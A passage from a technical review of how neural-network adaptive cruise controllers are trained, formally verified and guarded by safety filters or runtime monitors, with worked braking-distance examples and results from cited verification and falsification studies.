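The average cost also depends on the traffic used in training. Suppose a controller fails whenever the lead car brakes very hard, and this happens in 1 of 1,000 training runs. Its average cost is 0.001, well within a limit of 0.01. On a road where such braking occurs in 1 of 20 runs, the same controller's average cost is 0.05, five times the limit. Selvaraj and colleagues removed lane changes from their data and left cut-ins to future work, so their limit doesn't cover cut-ins.

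Some methods try to apply the safety condition to each situation instead of to the average. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one called feasible actor-critic, which replaces the single penalty weight λ with a function λ(s) of the state s. The weight can then be high when the car closes in on slow traffic and zero on an empty road, so safe driving in one situation no longer offsets danger in another. However, λ(s) is also learned, so its values are least reliable in states that were rare in training.

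Jiang and colleagues changed the cost function instead. Theirs depends on whether the car can still stay safe over the coming seconds, given its dynamics and possible disturbances, so it penalises states from which the car can no longer stay safe, even before a collision. They approximated the set of safe states from recordings of extreme driving and trained a SAC controller with a PID-regulated multiplier. In simulations and with a real vehicle on slippery surfaces, the controller reached its goal more often than the baselines, drove more smoothly and kept larger safety margins. The task was swerving around a sudden obstacle, not following a car, but the cost function would suit cruise control, where a car can also reach states from which it can no longer stay safe.

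Researchers who train a controller to be safe do not always rely on that training alone. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses a reward that penalises low times to collision. It warns that the trained controller may still cause unsafe situations or collisions, so it adds a rule that overrides the controller's commands.

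### What distance costs in road capacity

A stricter limit on distance uses up road space. If every car in a full lane drives at speed v and keeps exactly the safe distance, the number of cars per hour is

flow = 3,600 × v / (L + d_default + T_gap × v)

where L is the length of a car. The table uses v = 30 m/s, L = 5 m and d_default = 10 m. Its last column shows what the extra distance buys: the longest delay with which a car can respond and still stop without contact, if both cars brake equally hard.

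| T_gap | Gap | Cars per hour and lane | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 40 m | 2,400 | 1.33 s |
| 1.4 s | 52 m | 1,895 | 1.73 s |
| 1.8 s | 64 m | 1,565 | 2.13 s |

Increasing the time gap from 1.0 to 1.4 s reduces the lane's capacity by 21 percent. No training method can avoid this loss as long as speed and car length stay the same, but it matters only when the lane is nearly full. At 1,000 cars an hour, the cars are on average 108 m apart from front to front, which leaves enough room for all three settings.

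### Trade-off or gains on both sides

The studies of constrained and adaptive training found that safety sometimes reduced performance and sometimes did not. The clearest trade-off is in *Adaptive Autopilot*, where the aggressive version resembled its human model less because the reward favoured copying drivers who follow at less than 1 s, but the constraint forbade following that closely. For the other two styles, safety reduced performance by almost nothing. The wall-crossing task also showed a trade-off, as the method with the most reward had the most violations.

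SFRL-ACC and *SAINT-ACC* both report gains in safety and performance, but those gains depend on the baseline. SFRL-ACC was compared with a slow MPC, and *SAINT-ACC* with fixed thresholds. A controller that reacts late or applies one threshold to all traffic is less safe and performs worse than it could, so a better one can improve both, as the corrected networks of Kresse and colleagues did. Once a controller no longer has such faults, increasing the following distance means giving up something else, which in dense traffic is road capacity.

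"Performance" also means different things in these results. Zhao and colleagues measured smoothness, fuel use and how well the car held its speed, all of which can improve if the car keeps a longer gap and brakes earlier. None of these measures includes the road space a longer gap takes up. Selvaraj and colleagues used only one limit, 1 s, and Zhao and colleagues only one threshold, 4 s. Training the same network with several limits, and plotting violations against lane capacity for each, would show where safety and capacity stop improving together.

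## Proving that a network keeps its distance

A limit on average cost still permits some violations, and test runs can only put an upper bound on how often they happen. By the calculation used for the benchmark's 100 random runs, engineers would need about 3 million runs without a violation to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one run in a million breaks the safe distance. At 50 s each, those runs add up to almost five years of driving, and engineers would have to repeat them after every change to the network.

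Some researchers therefore want a mathematical proof that covers every situation within a stated range. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, argue that a cruise controller must be safe however long the trip lasts, which no finite test can establish. In another example, they trained a network to steer a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 steps without a crash. When they tried to prove it safe, they found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of its input range. The test had drawn gusts uniformly at random, which almost never produces the particular sequences that lead to failure.

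### Following all runs at once

Reachability analysis replaces single runs with sets. It computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from a given range of starting states. For a cruise controller that issues a command every 0.1 s, it works like this:

1. Begin with the set of all permitted starting states.
2. Compute a set that contains every command the network could give in those states.
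3. Compute a set that contains every state the two cars could reach in the next 0.1 s under those commands.
4. Check that the gap is at least the safe distance everywhere in this set, then go back to step 2 with the new set.

Fifty rounds cover 5 s. If every check succeeds, no run from the starting range can violate the requirement during that time.

The standard test problem comes from *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019). It has since become part of the yearly ARCH competition, which has a category for proofs as well as the one for falsification tools. The competition's network has five layers of 20 neurons, was trained with model predictive control (MPC), and receives the same five inputs as the MathWorks controller. The lead car starts 79 to 100 m ahead at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the ego car drives at 30 to 30.2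 m/s. The lead car then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². For the next 5 s, the gap must not fall below the safe distance, which is calculated as in the MathWorks example.

All four tools in the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP proved that the network keeps its distance (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). On the same hardware, immrax took 0.12 s, JuliaReach 0.49 s, CROWN-Reach 2.9 s and CORA 3.2 s. In 2019, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues needed about 305 s for an early proof with a tool called NNV on an ordinary desktop computer. The immrax result is for a slightly different system, because that tool assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of every 0.1 s. This difference can affect the result, as on a pendulum problem where immrax found a violation but the other three tools proved that the requirement was met.

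The cruise-control problem is not a hard test of the network. Even from the least favourable start, an ego car that ignored the lead car and held 30.2 m/s would have a gap of about 67 m after 5 s, some 15 m more than the safe distance. It would first violate the safe distance between 6 and 7 s, but the proof stops at 5 s. The proof does rule out a network that speeds up at the wrong moment, since a constant command of 2 m/s² would leave the car about 17 m too close by the end. But it covers only one moderate braking manoeuvre, which begins with plenty of room between the cars.

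### Why a safe network can fail the proof

The exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute, so the tools compute a simpler, larger set that contains it, a method called over-approximation. A proof that the larger set is safe therefore covers every state the system can reach. A failed proof is inconclusive, because the violation may be in a state that no real run could reach.

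A small example shows how the error grows. Suppose a car is travelling at between 20 and 22 m/s, and once a second its controller sets the braking, in m/s², equal to the car's speed above 20 m/s. The braking then ranges from zero at 20 m/s to 2 m/s² at 22 m/s. After one second the car is travelling at exactly 20 m/s, whatever its starting speed.

Suppose that a tool stores only the range of speeds and the range of commands, without recording that the hardest braking occurs at the highest speed. It must then allow for a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² and a car at 22 m/s that does not brake, so after one second its range is 18 to 22 m/s. After two seconds the range is 16 to 24 m/s. Its width doubles every second and reaches 2,048 m/s after ten seconds, although the real car has settled at a single speed.

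Manzanas Lopez and colleagues warned in 2019 that simply joining a tool for networks to a tool for differential equations leads to severe errors of this kind. Current tools limit these errors by using sets that preserve how quantities depend on one another, or by splitting the starting range into small pieces and analysing each separately.

These remedies do not always work. On the competition's quadrotor problem, simulations suggested that the controller was correct, but JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting range a hundred times narrower in each uncertain quantity. CORA proved it for the full range in 33 s, and CROWN-Reach did so in almost an hour after splitting the range into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach's failure therefore came from its calculation, not the network. On a spacecraft docking problem, CORA's sets grew out of control although the simulated runs looked stable. That problem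 remains unsolved, so nobody knows whether the network or the method is at fault.

The way a network is trained can make a proof easier. For a robot navigation task, the competition provides one ordinary network and one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. CORA took 412 s for the ordinary network and 2.3 s for the one trained on sets.

### An invariant for a trip of any length

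The error in reachability analysis can grow with each round, and longer periods take more rounds, so its guarantees usually cover only seconds. Teuber and colleagues avoid this time limit with an invariant, a condition that stays true as long as the controller obeys certain rules. In their method, VerSAILLE, they prove that a set of permitted actions is safe, derive a condition on the network from that set, and then check whether the network meets the condition.

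In their cruise-control example, the lead car holds its speed and the controller acts at least every T seconds. Let B be the strongest braking available and c the closing speed. The invariant is

gap > 0 and 2 × B × gap ≥ c²

This is the braking-distance rule that separates lost states from those in which full braking can still prevent a crash. The permitted actions are the ones that preserve it:

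- Full braking is always permitted.
- Coasting, with no acceleration, is permitted if 2 × B × (gap − c × T) > c².
- Any other acceleration a within the car's limits is permitted if 2 × B × (gap − c × T − ½ × a × T²) > (c + a × T)², and if the gap cannot reach zero before the next command.

The coasting condition requires enough room to brake after T seconds at the present closing speed. The last condition requires the same for a car whose speed changes during those T seconds.

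Some signs in these formulas differ from those in the original. Teuber and colleagues use the relative speed, which equals −c and is negative when the ego car is approaching. Braking is negative in their main model, but the conditions in their appendix are correct only if braking is positive. Here braking is negative throughout.

If a car can brake at 6 m/s², is closing at c = 10 m/s and issues a command every 0.1 s, then c² is 100 m²/s² and coasting for one step uses up 1 m of the gap.

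| Gap | 2 × B × gap | After coasting for 0.1 s | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 120 | 108 | coast |
| 9 m | 108 | 96 | only brake |
| 8 m | 96 | 84 | nothing prevents a crash |

At 9 m the car has to brake, but not yet fully. Braking at 2 m/s² for one step leaves a gap of 8.01 m and a closing speed of 9.8 m/s, which just satisfies the invariant (96.12 against 96.04). After that, the car has to brake almost fully to keep satisfying it.

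The proof that the gap always stays positive uses induction. The car starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, and every permitted action leads to another such state, so the invariant holds after any number of commands. Teuber and colleagues write the proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with continuous motion. A program called KeYmaera X checks the proof.

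The second step turns the permitted actions into a condition on the network, whose command must be a permitted action for every gap and closing speed that satisfy the invariant. An existing method, ModelPlex, automatically derives a formula for this condition. The formula contains no differential equations or time horizon because the first step already accounts for the cars' motion. Engineers can therefore check the network by itself and still obtain a guarantee for the closed loop. After retraining the network, they repeat only this check.

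### Checking the network

The third step is difficult because the condition contains squares, while the fast programs for checking neural networks accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic to handle the squared terms. It works on networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the inputs.

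Mosaic first encloses each curved boundary in the condition between straight lines. It then divides the possible inputs into regions that do not overlap and sends each region, with only linear conditions, to an existing checker. For cruise control this takes about 20 queries. When the checker reports a possible violation, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network is linear and tests the original curved condition there. This test is quick because it involves only the gap and the relative speed.

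The exact test removes false alarms caused by the straight-line approximations. For one cruise controller, it rejected between 1,306 and 5,658 suspect regions, depending on how closely the lines followed the curves. Given enough time, Mosaic therefore ends with either a proof or a real counterexample, whereas reachability analysis can end with neither. A counterexample is a command outside the permitted set, which does not always lead to a crash because a later command may still prevent it.

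Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise controllers with PPO, one with two layers of 64 units and one with four. They checked gaps of up to 100 m and relative speeds of up to 200 m/s in either direction, with the controller issuing a command at least every 0.1 s. Like Kresse and colleagues, they set the braking limit at an unrealistic 100 m/s².

The larger network gave unsafe commands for about 3 percent of its inputs. In one simulated crash, the wrong decision came at a gap of about 5 m and a closing speed of about 25 m/s. With the assumed brakes, the car needed only 3.1 m to avoid the collision, but braking at 6 m/s² it would have needed 52 m.

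The researchers also used the list of unsafe regions to train the larger network further. They did this twice, starting about 13 percent of the runs inside those regions. The new network passed the check everywhere except at gaps below 8 cm with a relative speed between −2 and 0.1 m/s. A car could still reach these conditions, so the guarantee for a trip of any length depends on a backup that brakes there. Kresse and colleagues had less success with similar retraining.

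The run times, in seconds, depend on how Mosaic approximates the curves:

| Approximation | Smaller network | Larger network | Larger network, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 228 | 277 |
| Coarse | 47 | 87 | 124 |
| Medium | 53 | 300 | 70 |
| Fine | 92 | 139 | 102 |

A closer approximation causes fewer false alarms in some cases but also creates more queries, so it does not always save time.

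The researchers compared their program with four reachability tools from the 2022 competition, using 0.009 percent of the states the program had covered. NNV took 711 s to prove safety for 0.1 s. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR produced no result. Six general-purpose solvers for mathematical formulas also failed on the full problem because they ran out of memory, passed the 12-hour limit or stopped without an answer.

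This comparison favours Mosaic, since the reachability tools were designed for a different problem. CORA and JuliaReach solve the competition's own cruise-control problem in seconds. The more telling result is that NNV, with one choice of settings, "verified" the original network, which the researchers already knew to be unsafe. To prove an unlimited guarantee with NNV, they had to replace the curved set of starting states with a simpler one, and they left out a strip along its edge. States near the edge leave the least room for error, so the network was most likely to fail there.

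Network size still limits verification. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues checked had 270 ReLU units. These networks were for advising aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and a full analysis of one took up to five and a half hours. The competition's networks also have fewer than a thousand neurons.

### A lead car that may brake

A lead car that never changes speed is a poor model of traffic. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero and the invariant holds for any positive gap, even 1 m. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) removed the constant-speed assumption in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, a study of a simulated highway driver. Their lead car may brake or accelerate within its limits at any moment. The ego car's reaction time and braking may also vary, as long as it reacts within T seconds and can always brake at a guaranteed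 minimum rate.

Their invariant compares the places where the two cars would stop. If b_ego is the braking that the ego car can always achieve and b_lead the hardest braking of the lead car, the clear gap has to satisfy

gap > v_ego² / (2 × b_ego) − v_lead² / (2 × b_lead)

The cars must also be far enough apart at the start. Suppose both travel at 30 m/s, the ego car can always brake at 5 m/s² and the lead car may brake at 8 m/s². The ego car needs 90 m to stop and the lead car 56.25 m, so the gap must exceed 33.75 m. If the ego car reacts every 0.1 s, it may coast only if the gap exceeds 36.75 m, and accelerate at 2 m/s² only if the gap exceeds 37.96 m.

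Prebet and colleagues trained two networks in highway-env, a simulator of motorway driving. At each step the network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. Both drove without fault in their own simulations. In 3.6 hours, the Mosaic software found 14,917 regions where the first network made unsafe choices. Simulations started in these regions produced 538 crashes with the simulator's normal lead car and 3,593 with a lead car that made an emergency stop.

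In a separate test, the lead car braked hard and the ego car had only its guaranteed minimum braking. The first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run began in a state from which braking could still prevent a crash. A runtime monitor based on the same condition prevented all of these crashes. The researchers attribute the network's failures to its training, because the simulator's other cars follow the intelligent driver model, which rarely produces emergency stops, and because the network had learned to rely on full braking power.

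The second network was trained differently. In each control round, a car now began an emergency stop with a probability of 15 percent, and most runs started in states that satisfied the invariant. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking lead car. This is some of the best evidence that a lack of hard braking in training makes a controller unsafe. However, the second network was also smaller and its car's brakes always worked at the same strength, so the improvement may not be due to the training alone.

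The second network also failed the proof. The software found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours, and simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes with the normal lead car and 8,713 with the braking one. The researchers chose the starting points to cause trouble, so these counts are not crash rates, but they do reveal thousands of crashes that did not appear in the 1,000 clean runs.

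Some of the crashes came from the simulator's coarse time steps. In 221 cases the car crashed even when it braked fully from the start, which the proof rules out. With finer steps, the car no longer crashed under full braking, but in almost all of these cases it still crashed when the network controlled it.

The original simulator did not match its written description either. Its "brake" command lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the command reduced the target to 15 m/s, and the car accelerated. A proof based on the written description would have been correct but would not have applied to that car. Prebet and colleagues therefore changed the commands before training their own networks.

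### What the proofs assume

All these proofs rely on a model of the cars, and small errors in the model can eliminate the whole safety margin. The methods for trips of any length assume that the network receives the true gap and speeds. In the example with 6 m/s² braking, suppose the sensor reports a gap of 10 m when the real gap is 9 m. The network may coast because of the incorrect reading. A tenth of a second later, the real gap is 8 m, and the car can no longer avoid the collision.

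The available braking matters just as much. If a wet road reduces it from 6 to 4 m/s², a car closing at 10 m/s needs a gap of 12.5 m instead of 8.3 m, so 10 m is no longer enough. In the highway study, braking can vary, but an engineer still has to specify a minimum that the car will always achieve. A lower minimum makes the guarantee more reliable but requires a longer gap. For more than two cars, Prebet and colleagues also assumed that each car was faster than the one behind it.

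VerSAILLE's example and the highway study prove only that the cars do not touch. In the 6 m/s² example, a car that starts braking fully at a gap of 9 m matches the lead car's speed after 1.7 s, when the gap is 0.67 m. That run satisfies the proof, but a passenger would not consider it safe. With the ego car at 30 m/s and the lead car at 20 m/s, the invariant allows a gap of 8.4 m, while the MathWorks formula requires 52 m.

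Replacing the gap with the gap minus 10 m in every condition would give a stricter invariant, one that keeps the cars at least 10 m apart if the lead car's speed is constant. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the smallest acceptable gap would rise from 8.3 to 18.3 m. The competition's cruise-control problem uses the full safe distance, but only for 5 s and one manoeuvre.

None of the proofs measures performance. Full braking is always a permitted action when following another car, so a network that always brakes fully passes VerSAILLE's check. Speed tracking, comfort and traffic flow depend on the network's training, and engineers have to test them separately.

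## Adding a safety layer or a second controller

A safety proof has to cover the whole network, and engineers must repeat the check whenever they retrain it. They can instead leave the network unproven and put a much simpler component between it and the car. The network optimises speed, comfort and economy, while the simpler component keeps the distance to the vehicle ahead. Safety then depends on a formula of a few terms that an engineer can analyse by hand, and engineers can change the network without a new proof.

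### A filter on the acceleration

The best-known component of this kind for cruise control goes back to Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada (2014), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*. They used the half-the-speedometer rule, under which the gap D in metres must be at least 1.8 times the ego car's speed v in m/s. The margin is therefore

h = D − 1.8 × v

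and the car obeys the rule as long as h is not negative. A control barrier function is a margin of this kind that some permitted command can always keep from falling too fast. In its simplest form, which *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) sets out, the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a constant that the engineer chooses. With γ = 0.5 per second, a car with a margin of 20 m may lose it at up to 10 m per second, and a car with a margin of 2 m at only 1 m per second. At zero the margin may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative. (The 2014 version used a function that grows to infinity as the margin runs out. In the later simulations, the simpler form gave smoother commands.)

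The condition translates directly into a limit on acceleration. The gap changes at the rate v_lead − v, and the required distance changes at 1.8 times the acceleration a, so

v_lead − v − 1.8 × a ≥ −γ × h

a ≤ (v_lead − v + γ × h) / 1.8

A filter calculates this limit at every step and passes on either the network's command or the limit, whichever is lower.

Suppose γ is 0.5 per second and the ego car is travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 m, so that h is 6 m. The ego car may accelerate at up to 1.7 m/s² if the lead car is also travelling at 30 m/s. It must brake at about 1.1 m/s² or harder if the lead car is travelling at 25 m/s. If the lead car is travelling at 10 m/s, the ego car must brake at about 9.4 m/s² or harder, which is beyond the braking ability of many cars.

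The formula does not include the lead car's acceleration, because the rate at which the gap changes depends only on the two cars' speeds. The filter will therefore keep the distance however hard the lead car brakes, provided that the ego car can brake as hard as the formula requires.

Ames and colleagues' design, which has no neural network, solves a small optimisation problem at every step. The optimisation can relax the target speed but never the distance rule. The structure also suits other controllers, and the 2016 paper demonstrates this by adding a barrier to a simple linear steering controller that keeps a car in its lane.

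### Why the filter needs braking limits

Behind the lead car at 10 m/s, the filter commands braking of 9.4 m/s², which is more than necessary. Constant braking at 6.3 m/s² would preserve the 1.8 rule, and 3.3 m/s² would avoid a collision. The filter brakes harder because it limits how fast the margin may shrink at each moment. But if the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², as in the MathWorks model, no permitted command meets that limit and the cars collide.

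A car that cuts in can create this situation at once. On a long approach, the outcome depends on γ. Suppose that the network holds 30 m/s towards a distant lead car at 10 m/s, and that the filter does all the braking:

| γ per second | Gap when braking begins | Strongest braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 121 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 94 m | 3.9 m/s² |
| 1.0 | 74 m | 5.3 m/s² |

A smaller γ makes the car brake earlier and more gently. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) relies on this effect in its cruise-control example, where a small enough parameter keeps the command within the braking limit. But the right value depends on the traffic. At a closing speed of 30 m/s instead of 20, γ = 0.3 leads to braking at 4.4 m/s². *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) simulated cruise control behind a braking lead car and found that whether any permitted command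 exists depends heavily on such parameters. Adjusting them during the drive can help.

Ames and colleagues instead built the braking limit b into the margin, by also subtracting the braking distance behind a steady lead car. When the ego car is the faster one, the new margin is

h_F = D − 1.8 × v − (v − v_lead)² / (2 × b)

With their braking limit of 0.3 g (2.94 m/s²), the formula requires a gap of 122 m for a car at 30 m/s behind one at 10 m/s. This is more than necessary because the formula still reserves 54 m, the gap for a speed of 30 m/s, after the car has slowed to 10 m/s. The 2016 paper derives the exact requirement and extends it to a lead car that may brake. The table applies its formulas to an ego car at 30 m/s, with each braking car limited to 0.3 g.

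| Lead speed | 1.8 rule alone | 2014 formula, steady lead car | Exact, steady lead car | Exact, lead car may brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 54 m | 58 m | 54 m | 54 m |
| 20 m/s | 54 m | 71 m | 58 m | 90 m |
| 10 m/s | 54 m | 122 m | 91 m | 141 m |

In the last row, allowing for braking by the lead car adds 50 m. A filter designed for steady traffic would permit gaps that are too short in that case if the lead car stopped, while one designed for the worst case would slow the car well before most drivers would.

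Ames and colleagues simulated both versions with a lead car at a steady 13.9 m/s. The ego car started 100 m behind at 20 m/s, with a set speed of 24 m/s. Without the braking limit, it kept its distance but exceeded 0.3 g when accelerating and when braking. With the limits on acceleration and braking, it stayed within 0.3 g, but it approached its set speed more slowly, braked earlier and kept a longer gap.

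### Falling back to full braking

A runtime monitor needs less computation than a filter. Before the car carries out each command from the network, the monitor checks whether full braking would still be enough to keep the car safe afterward. If not, the car brakes fully instead. The check can use either the braking invariant from Teuber and colleagues' proofs or the condition that h_F is at least zero, which protects the whole following distance rather than only preventing contact.

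The choice of check determines when the monitor intervenes. For example, suppose an ego car at 30 m/s approaches a lead car travelling at a steady 10 m/s. The ego car can brake at 6 m/s² and receives a command every 0.1 s. A monitor that only prevents contact lets the network hold the car's speed until the gap is about 35 m. A monitor that uses the exact version of the 1.8 rule intervenes at about 63 m. The filter with γ = 0.5 intervenes at 94 m and never brakes harder than 3.9 m/s².

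The monitor therefore restricts the network less, but its interventions are abrupt and can repeat in quick succession. After one step of full braking, the car may again have just enough room for the network's command, so the commands alternate between braking and accelerating. An engineer can prevent this by making the monitor keep braking until the margin has grown by a few metres, but this slows the car more than necessary.

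Among recent tests of learned following controllers with a safety layer, the highway simulations by Prebet and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that the layer helps. They ran the same network with and without a safety monitor, and the monitor prevented the network's crashes. Tayab and colleagues (2026) kept their collision-avoidance check on throughout, so its contribution to their collision-free results is unknown.

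### Combining an MPC with a network

A second controller can also share the driving all the time. Safety standards for road vehicles recommend redundant components, and Song and colleagues took this as a reason to test combinations of the classical controller and a network in their 2022 benchmark. For cruise control they built four:

- Scenario switching picks one of the two controllers according to the state of the system. One might take over after a large error because it recovers quickly, and the other might hold a small error in steady conditions.
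- Fast random switching picks one of them by chance every 0.1 s.
- Slow random switching does so every 1 s.
- Averaging sends the car the mean of the two commands.

The researchers ran the same four falsification searches as for the single controllers, 30 times each. The table shows how many runs found a violation of the safe distance.

| Combination | Global Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR | Total out of 120 |
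|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario switching | 0 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Random, every 0.1 s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random, every 1 s | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Averaging | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

All four combinations failed in fewer searches than the MPC alone, which failed in 21. For scenario switching, the improvement could be chance, since most of it comes from the CMA-ES searches, where scenario switching failed in 11 and the MPC in 16. No combination did better than the best single controller, the DDPG network, which failed in only two searches.

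Song and colleagues recommend scenario switching, even though the searches made it fail more often than the other combinations, because it chooses a controller based on the system's current state. It also had a good average speed error compared with the MPC, while random switching and averaging did less well. They found scenario switching best in most cases when they judged several requirements across four systems.

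Their falsification results do not support the preference for scenario switching. In a chemical reactor, the searches made scenario switching fail 25 times in 120 attempts, while averaging failed once and fast random switching never failed. In an engine's fuel control, only slow random switching failed, and in a water tank, none of the combinations failed. The case for scenario switching therefore depends on its performance and on the expectation that an engineer can improve its switching rule.

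Two effects may explain the good record of fast random switching, but they don't make it a sensible design. The simulated car responds to commands with a time constant of 0.5 s, so it smooths out changes made every 0.1 s and drives roughly as if it received the average command. Random switching also makes the search harder, because the same lead-car signal can produce a different run each time.

Averaging the two commands can weaken braking in an emergency. If the MPC commands full braking at 3 m/s² and the network commands no acceleration, the car brakes at 1.5 m/s². None of these designs gives the safer command priority, as a filter or monitor would.

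### Switching within proven limits

In *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2020) used a switch to choose between a DDPG network and a linear controller, whose command is a fixed weighted sum of the errors in gap and speed. For each controller, they first calculated a set of states that the car never leaves while that controller is in use. The switch may choose a controller only when the current state lies in that controller's set. The car therefore stays within the two sets combined, however often the switch changes controllers.

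Calculating the set for a network is the hard part. Wang and colleagues divided the possible states into boxes and approximated the network in each box with a polynomial. They treated the largest approximation error as an extra disturbance, so the guarantee still holds for the real network.

A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, chose which controller to use. Its reward fell as the control commands grew larger, and it received a penalty for choosing a controller outside its set. If it still made such a choice, a guard rule discarded the choice and picked a safe controller at random.

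The researchers ran every method for 10 s from each of the same 500 random starting states. They measured energy as the sum of the absolute values of all commands in a run.

| Method | Safe runs | Average energy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned switching | 100% | 835.7 |
| Linear controller alone | 97.4% | 854.8 |
| DDPG network alone | 99% | 997.5 |
| Random switching | 99.6% | 1,085.5 |

The percentages correspond to 0, 13, 5 and 2 unsafe runs. Learned switching was safe in all 500 runs even with the guard rule turned off, and it used 16 percent less energy than the network alone. It used only 2 percent less than the linear controller, but no method could have saved much more, because holding the target speed against resistance already takes about 800 units.

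Drawing the starting states from the two sets combined favoured switching, because a single controller sometimes began outside its own set, where it had no guarantee. Random switching had the same disadvantage because it ignored the sets.

The study also used an unusual definition of "safe". The gap had to stay between 120 and 180 m and the ego car's speed between 25 and 55 m/s, if its unlabelled figures are in metres and m/s. A gap of 181 m therefore counted as unsafe, and so did a gap of 119 m, even though the 1.8 rule requires only 99 m at 55 m/s. The linear controller's 13 failures were therefore not necessarily close to crashes.

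The lead car's speed varied at random between 36 and 44 m/s, so the test contained no emergency braking. When Wang and colleagues doubled this variation, learned switching was still safe in every run. At four times the original variation, it was unsafe in some runs, but its safety rate fell more slowly than those of the other methods. The guarantee covers only the disturbance that the engineer assumed in the calculation.

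The method also becomes impractical for larger systems. This cruise controller has only two state variables, the gap and the ego car's speed. Calculating one network's set took about two hours for an oscillator that also has two state variables, and Wang and colleagues warn that the effort rises drastically with more variables. A formula-based filter avoids this calculation because it does not require analysing the network.

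### What a safety layer costs

The most visible drawback of the filter is unnecessary braking. Suppose another car cuts in 40 m ahead, with both cars travelling at 30 m/s. The margin is −14 m, and the filter with γ = 0.5 commands braking at 3.9 m/s² although the gap is not shrinking. A driver would probably ease off the accelerator and let the gap grow. A filter that accounts only for the car ahead would also override a network that was leaving room for a truck behind, as Chen, Gong and Yang's network does.

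Designers can soften the safety limits. Kee and colleagues let their controller violate its limits for moving obstacles by a bounded amount, with a penalty, because strict limits often left it with no permitted command. They kept the distance rule for the lead car strict. Softening the limits keeps the controller working in crowded scenes, but the softened limits no longer guarantee safety.

A second drawback is that the filter depends on accurate measurements. With γ = 0.5, the permitted acceleration rises by 0.28 m/s² for every metre by which the sensor overstates the gap, and by 0.56 m/s² for every 1 m/s by which it overstates the lead car's speed. If the radar falsely detects a stationary object 60 m ahead, the filter in a car travelling at 30 m/s requires 15 m/s² of braking, so the car brakes as hard as it can. If the radar misses a real car, the filter imposes no limit. A network that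 uses the same radar receives the same wrong data, so the second component adds no protection against this fault.

The filter also needs a correct model of the ego car. Its formula assumes that the car reaches the commanded acceleration immediately. If another car cuts in exactly at the safe distance while the ego car is closing at 5 m/s, a response lag of 0.5 s lets the gap fall nearly 2 m below the safe distance before the filter restores it. AL-Sunni, Almubarak and Dolan (2025), in *Safety Embedded Adaptive Control Using Barrier States*, note that barrier methods require full knowledge of the system's dynamics, and they list parameter tuning and limits on the command among the open problems. Their method estimates unknown parameters during operation, and they tested it on several systems, including a simulated cruise controller. Neither that controller nor the one used by Kee and colleagues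 is a neural network.

The last drawback arises when engineers add the filter to a network that is already trained. The car always followed the network's commands during training, but the filter may override them, which leads to situations that the training did not cover.

A safety filter could push the network in MathWorks' DDPG example outside its training range. One of the network's three inputs is the accumulated speed error, measured against the set speed as long as the gap exceeds the safe distance. Suppose the set speed is 30 m/s and the filter holds the ego car 1.8 s × 27 m/s = 48.6 m behind a lead car driving at 27 m/s. Because this gap exceeds the example's safe distance of 47.8 m, the speed error is still measured against 30 m/s, and the accumulated error grows by 3 m every second for as long as the car follows. Training episodes lasted at most 60 s, so on a long trip this input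 would move far outside the range covered in training. The filter would still keep the distance, but the car might surge when the lead car leaves the lane.

Training with the filter in place would let the network learn how the car responds, but if the filter always prevents a collision, the network receives no penalty for driving towards one and may come to depend on the filter. A penalty for each correction would discourage this. To find out whether it works for cruise control, researchers would have to train the same network with and without the filter, then compare how often the filter steps in and how smoothly the car drives.

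## Repairing an unsafe network

Repair tries to remove a network's faults before it is used on the road, whereas a safety layer leaves them in place and overrides the unsafe commands as they occur. Repair is appealing because an unsafe controller often drives well most of the time. Teuber and colleagues' larger network, for example, gave unsafe commands for only about 3 percent of its inputs. If engineers could correct only those commands, they would keep the speed tracking and comfort that the network had learned.

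Repairing a neural-network controller is harder than repairing an image classifier, where the right answer for each picture is known. With a controller, engineers can't tell whether braking at 0.8 m/s² at one moment was enough until they see the rest of the drive. A network's weights also affect its commands in many situations at once, so correcting them for one situation can make them worse in another.

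### Correcting a run, then retraining

Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOREPAIR*, deal with the missing answers by searching for them in simulation. Their method, AutoRepair, has five steps:

1. Simulate many runs with different lead-car behaviour and pick out those with a negative robustness value for the safety requirement.
2. Find the moments at which the violation begins and ends.
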